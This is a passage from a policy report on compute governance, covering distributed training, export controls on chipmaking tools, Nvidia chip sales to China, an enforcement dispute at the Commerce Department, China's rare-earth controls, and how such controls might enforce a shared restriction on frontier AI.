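Covenant-72B came from what its developers say was the largest run of this kind over the ordinary internet by March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, based on a standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token. That is roughly a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ run, and a single cluster of 750 H100s could match it in less than three weeks.

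Spreading a training run across many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. For the larger run, a laboratory would still have to obtain 160,000 H100s, at a cost of about $4 billion, and place them at more than 200 sites to keep each site below the threshold. Distributed training therefore threatens inspectors' ability to find a project more than suppliers' ability to refuse it chips. BIS could apply its threshold to the combined compute only after discovering that the sites were linked.

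### What still takes large amounts of compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that a shortage of compute makes it harder to run experiments and serve users, as well as to train the final model. Researchers test many ideas on smaller models before a large training run, and some that work at a small scale fail at a larger one. A lab with few chips has to test fewer ideas or wait for others to publish their results.

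Reinforcement learning has increased this burden. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rises from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67 to 7 percent. Calculations based on a single training run, including the one for 750 chips, can therefore leave out much of the compute a developer needs to create a new capability. They leave out less for a developer that can distil another developer's results.

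A lack of chips most directly limits how many copies of a model a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to employees and argues that a country with ten times the compute can put about ten times as many to work. This disadvantage grows in proportion to the compute shortage, not with its logarithm. A 16-fold shortage may put a model only months behind, but its owner can still run only about a sixteenth as many copies of an equally demanding model.

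Chinese companies have already run short of the computing capacity they need to serve users. Moonshot's users complained that Kimi K2 was slow after its launch in July 2025, and a year later the company paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. A small laboratory with a strong model would be even more constrained. It could use a few copies for research, fraud or cyberattacks, but not serve a large country or run as many automated researchers as a developer with a hundred thousand chips.

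## Whether the supplier states keep restricting

A shortage of chips holds a developer back only while suppliers keep refusing to sell. Since 2018 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of a growing range of chipmaking tools, although the Dutch and Japanese governments acted largely because the United States pressed them. American policy on chips has been less steady. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It allowed the sales again three months later, and by the end of the year had agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip almost six times as powerful.

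### The negotiations over chipmaking tools

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept a joint list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The committee that ran it, CoCom, closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and any member can block a new restriction. Governments that wanted to restrict chipmaking tools therefore had to bargain with one another directly.

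The supplier states began by restricting EUV machines. A Chinese chipmaker ordered one from ASML in 2018. According to a January 2020 Reuters report, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. American rules generally covered a foreign product bound for China only if American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value, and ASML's machine fell short. The officials then lobbied the Dutch government, which let ASML's export licence expire in 2019 and did not renew it.

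The next talks were about immersion DUV machines. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* reconstructs them from interviews with former American and Dutch officials. The table combines that account with the main Japanese and American measures.

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking tool |
| January 2023 | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Reach an unpublished agreement |
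| June 2023 | Netherlands | Announces licences for ASML's best immersion machines |
| July 2023 | Japan | Begins restricting 23 types of equipment |
| October 2023 | United States | Claims power over older immersion machines with any American content |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricts more foreign-made tools, but exempts exports from the Netherlands and Japan |

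The United States restricted exports first in 2022, partly to persuade the Dutch to follow. The Dutch had complained about American sales of etching and deposition tools, which Chinese factories were using to make up for their lack of EUV machines. Those sales weakened a restriction that had cost ASML business. The American restrictions addressed this complaint and hurt American toolmakers, above all Lam Research.

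The Dutch government let ASML keep shipping some restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. Those 37 machines were about a fifth of the roughly 180 that China imported between 2021 and 2024. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29 percent in 2023. When American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, they objected, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences.

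The Dutch matched the American rules in 2024, which also gave them back control over licensing their own company's machines. Japan did much the same for toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron. Its rules do not name China and require licences for exports to all but 42 friendly countries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had still threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it went further, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

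South Korea had less say. The December 2024 rules barred sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and they covered memory made in South Korea by Samsung and SK Hynix because the companies use American technology to make it.

### Whether ASML gave the Netherlands leverage

If any company could give a small country power over the United States, it should be ASML. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, advises the EU to keep supporting such companies. Its *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) argues that they give Europe something to bargain with.

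Dylan's interviews suggest that ASML gave the Dutch little leverage over the United States. None of the former American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had made them hold back. From the start, they could have used the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology or software. One official called the rule a "pistol on the table". The officials held off mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because foreign companies might respond by redesigning their products without American parts. Several later thought they should have pushed harder.

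The Dutch could not easily have carried out a threat because ASML depends on the United States. It builds EUV machines under an American government licence, makes their light sources in San Diego and has a large research site in Connecticut. If the Netherlands withheld machines, the United States could withhold parts, or retaliate through finance or defence. Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if its rival cannot replace the input, would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would, and could not escalate to make the middle power give way. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two.

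This evidence is limited because the interviewees had left office and knew how the talks had ended, and the Americans among them may have little reason to credit Dutch pressure. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold EUV machines, so we don't know how American officials would have responded. But the possibility of such a threat did not worry those officials in the dispute over sales to China, so a threat might not make them close their own laboratories.

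### The American bill to bind allies

The MATCH Act, which American lawmakers introduced in April 2026, would require the administration to seek comparable restrictions from allies within 150 days, with a possible extension of 90. If the talks failed and further delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made tools itself. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department would also have to refuse licences for repairs and software updates at listed Chinese factories.

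The bill's supporters want to stop Chinese factories from buying from other countries what American companies cannot sell them. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act, but Congress was still deciding whether to add this bill too. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, expected it to be included.

European governments oppose the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU's trade commissioner as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both outlets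 belong to the Chinese state, which has an interest in publicising the quarrel, but they are reporting public statements.

Part of the objection is commercial, since China provided 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025 and should provide about 20 percent in 2026. Some Europeans also see a double standard. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) cites the Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis, who complained that Washington wanted to block sales of European machines to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there.

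Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The ban on servicing would therefore affect China's current output sooner than the ban on new sales. The article warns that Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, might then hire ASML's local staff and take ASML machines apart to learn from them. It also warns of shortages beyond AI, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which cars and household electronics use.

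### Selling Nvidia chips to China

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the American performance limits. When the government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a trade deal in which China resumed sales of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its Chinese revenue from the chip.

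Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the H20. It questioned the chip's security and later banned its import, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The January 2026 rule allowed licences case by case and capped exports to China at half of what American customers bought. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The revenue share gives the government a direct financial interest in approving sales.

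Few H200s reached China at first, when Chinese officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. The officials later approved some orders, and sales were larger by the autumn. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its third fiscal quarter, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*. If all of them were H200s at $25,000 each, Nvidia shipped about 96,000. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, so this would equal about 2 percent of the compute IFP attributes to China. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments.

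China's caution about importing chips makes sense if it wants both foreign compute and an independent chip industry. Letting companies buy freely would encourage their engineers to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. Rationing imports lets officials fill the worst shortages while making companies also buy from Huawei.

### The arguments for and against selling

Lutnick and Nvidia have argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That dependence gives the United States something to withhold later. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted by Global Times, thought that existing H20s and H200s could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for six to 12 months, but that they would struggle to expand their clusters for the next generation of models. This supports the claim that a cut-off would hurt, but each interruption also gives Chinese companies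 another reason to change suppliers.

Revenue from China can also pay for research that keeps American companies ahead. This argument is stronger for toolmakers than for Nvidia at present. IFP points out that Hopper chips use some of the same scarce memory, fabrication and packaging capacity as Nvidia's newer Blackwells. When supply is tight, making chips for China leaves fewer for other buyers, so some of Nvidia's revenue from China replaces revenue it would have earned elsewhere.

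A third argument is that American chips take customers from Huawei, which slows its progress. But Huawei already sells nearly every chip it can make, and Beijing can guarantee demand by requiring companies to buy Chinese chips. IFP therefore expects American sales to add to China's compute without much reducing its own chip production. The argument is stronger for chipmaking tools, as SMEE's early history suggests.

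IFP also expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. It estimated that unlimited H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on whether developers used Blackwell's fastest, least precise arithmetic.

Each ratio R converts to a lead in years of log R / log g, where g is the annual growth factor of effective compute at the frontier. If g is 12, the American lead would fall from 15–19 months to 1–9 months. This overstates the effect of the actual sales, because they were far from unlimited and China also has smuggled and rented chips. Still, it shows that one licensing decision could undo most of what years of controls on tools gained.

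### The dispute over enforcement

A rule has little effect if the responsible agency does not enforce it. In November 2026, investigators' suspicions about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, turned into a dispute over the Commerce Department and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Trump had publicly called for Huang's return and told CNBC that his own intervention was "very important", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. On 3 December, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) announces no charges against Megaspeed.

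Much of the rest is allegation. The table draws on CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs* and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The comments on Alice Huang and Nvidia's knowledge also come from MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* and The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

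| Allegation | Who makes it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick and his deputy, Jeffrey Kessler, stalled dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips | Four unnamed insiders | Lutnick's spokesman calls claims of interference "completely false" |
| Staff investigating Megaspeed had to send every request to Nvidia through Kessler | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg | The department says it acted "strictly by the book" |
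| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Unnamed American officials | China denies it; the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion |
| Nvidia ignored signs that customers were diverting chips | Members of Congress | Huang says Nvidia sold no restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them |

Trump has also said that, according to the attorney general, the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Congress is still investigating. The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

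Even if every allegation is false, the case shows how few people control this chokepoint. Kessler runs the small agency that licenses Nvidia's exports, and he answers to a president who wants to sell more American chips abroad. Congress can press them publicly, as it did in November, but its attention depends partly on events. For example, bills to tighten the controls had stalled for more than a year before the scandal.

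### China's rare-earth controls

Buyers can also press suppliers by withholding something in return. China's strongest means of doing so is its dominance in rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and coatings. The ores are fairly common, but the metals are so chemically alike that a refinery has to pass them through hundreds of separation stages. China does about 90 percent of the world's refining and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets.

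On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced large tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Officials approved licences slowly. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year before, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran short of magnets. Like the minor metals in Akimitsu's study, magnets make up a tiny part of a car's cost, but a shortage of them can halt its production.

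The United States retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip design software, which China could not quickly replace. But it lifted the restriction about five weeks later in return for China's agreement to speed up licences for rare earths, a chokepoint that China controlled.

China went further in October 2025, after the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China announced controls on five more rare earths and, like the United States, claimed power over products made abroad. From 1 December, certain foreign goods would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, or €240,000 for an EUV machine worth €240 million. Officials would have reviewed, case by case, exports for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, which would have given them a say over production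 for Nvidia and Apple.

Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, but both sides backed down after he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. China's rare-earth threat thus weakened American export controls, because blacklisted companies could again buy through unlisted subsidiaries. China also suspended its ban on gallium sales to the United States until 27 November 2026.

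The suspension did not cover the licences that China introduced in April 2025. The October rules were due to return in November 2026 unless China extended the pause, and because they were only suspended, China could use them in a later dispute.

China meets Dylan's three conditions better than the Netherlands does. Foreign manufacturers cannot quickly replace its refineries, it earns little of its export income from rare earths, and it has withstood American escalation. It has also put pressure on other countries in the chip supply chain. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order in November. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces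 and their suppliers.

The United States is trying to build its own supply of rare earths. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Japan's experience suggests that replacing China will take a long time. Japan began looking for other suppliers after China cut shipments in 2010, and more than a decade later it still bought about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent.

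### When the main supplier is also the host

In all these episodes, the United States was trying to restrict China. A general restriction on frontier AI would have to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other American companies that do most of the development. American export law governs chips that leave the country or change hands abroad, so a company training a model in Texas needs no export licence. Congress would have to pass a different kind of law to restrict that training.

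If the United States chose to restrict its own laboratories, it would be well placed to stop them from moving, because it could refuse them chips in most of the world and put pressure on the countries hosting them. If it chose not to restrict them, the other supplier states would have to restrain their most powerful ally.

| Country | What it could withhold | How the United States could resist |
|---|---|---|
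| Taiwan | Leading-edge chips and advanced packaging | Threaten to withhold arms and military support; use TSMC's factories in Arizona |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Buy more from Micron; put pressure on the military alliance |
| Japan | Wafers, photoresist and coating machines | Put pressure on the military alliance and on Japanese exports |
| Netherlands | New EUV machines, parts and servicing | Cut off the American light sources and technology in those machines |

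Taiwan could do the most damage soonest, because American companies cannot replace TSMC. It is also the least able to defy Washington, since it relies on American weapons against China. American companies provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, so refusing them would come close to shutting the company down. South Korea and Japan would risk the alliances that protect them. The four states would be harder to punish if they acted together, but nothing in the talks of 2018 to 2024 suggests they would. Each government bargained separately with Washington, mainly over its own companies.

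Even a complete cut-off would leave American laboratories with their existing chips. If new chips stopped arriving and methods improved as before, effective compute would grow only through better methods, about threefold a year instead of twelvefold. Progress would continue at

log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44

or a little under half its former pace. It might slow further, because researchers need compute to find better methods, and chips wear out. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories would keep receiving chips from Huawei. An ally that feared Chinese AI as much as American AI would have little reason to take part.

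### Using the same controls for a shared prohibition

Rival suppliers have cooperated before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment. Both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from building bombs. But the group did not limit its founders' own arsenals, so they had to negotiate those limits separately. A similar group could stop small laboratories from obtaining chips while American and Chinese companies continued to compete.

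Some current controls could help enforce a prohibition with little change. Export officials are learning to check who ultimately uses a chip, and the November 2026 rule requires them to distinguish recommender systems from models that generate text or images. Inspectors enforcing a prohibition would likewise have to tell permitted computing from forbidden training.

Other parts would need rebuilding. The Chip Security Act would cover chips that companies send abroad, but a shared prohibition would have to start with the much larger number in American data centres. The prohibition would also need inspectors in Chinese factories. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring large clusters regardless of who owns them, while current rules treat American and Chinese companies differently even when they use the same chips in the same building.

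The controls may also make agreement harder. They are meant to keep the United States ahead, and China could reasonably suspect that a treaty enforced through American chips would serve the same purpose. Each year of restriction also leaves China with more factories, memory plants and toolmakers of its own, all of which inspectors would have to cover under a treaty. But the United States could also offer to relax the controls, letting China buy chips for permitted uses in return for limits on both countries' laboratories. That offer would lose value if Washington had already approved the sales in exchange for a quarter of the revenue or for magnets.
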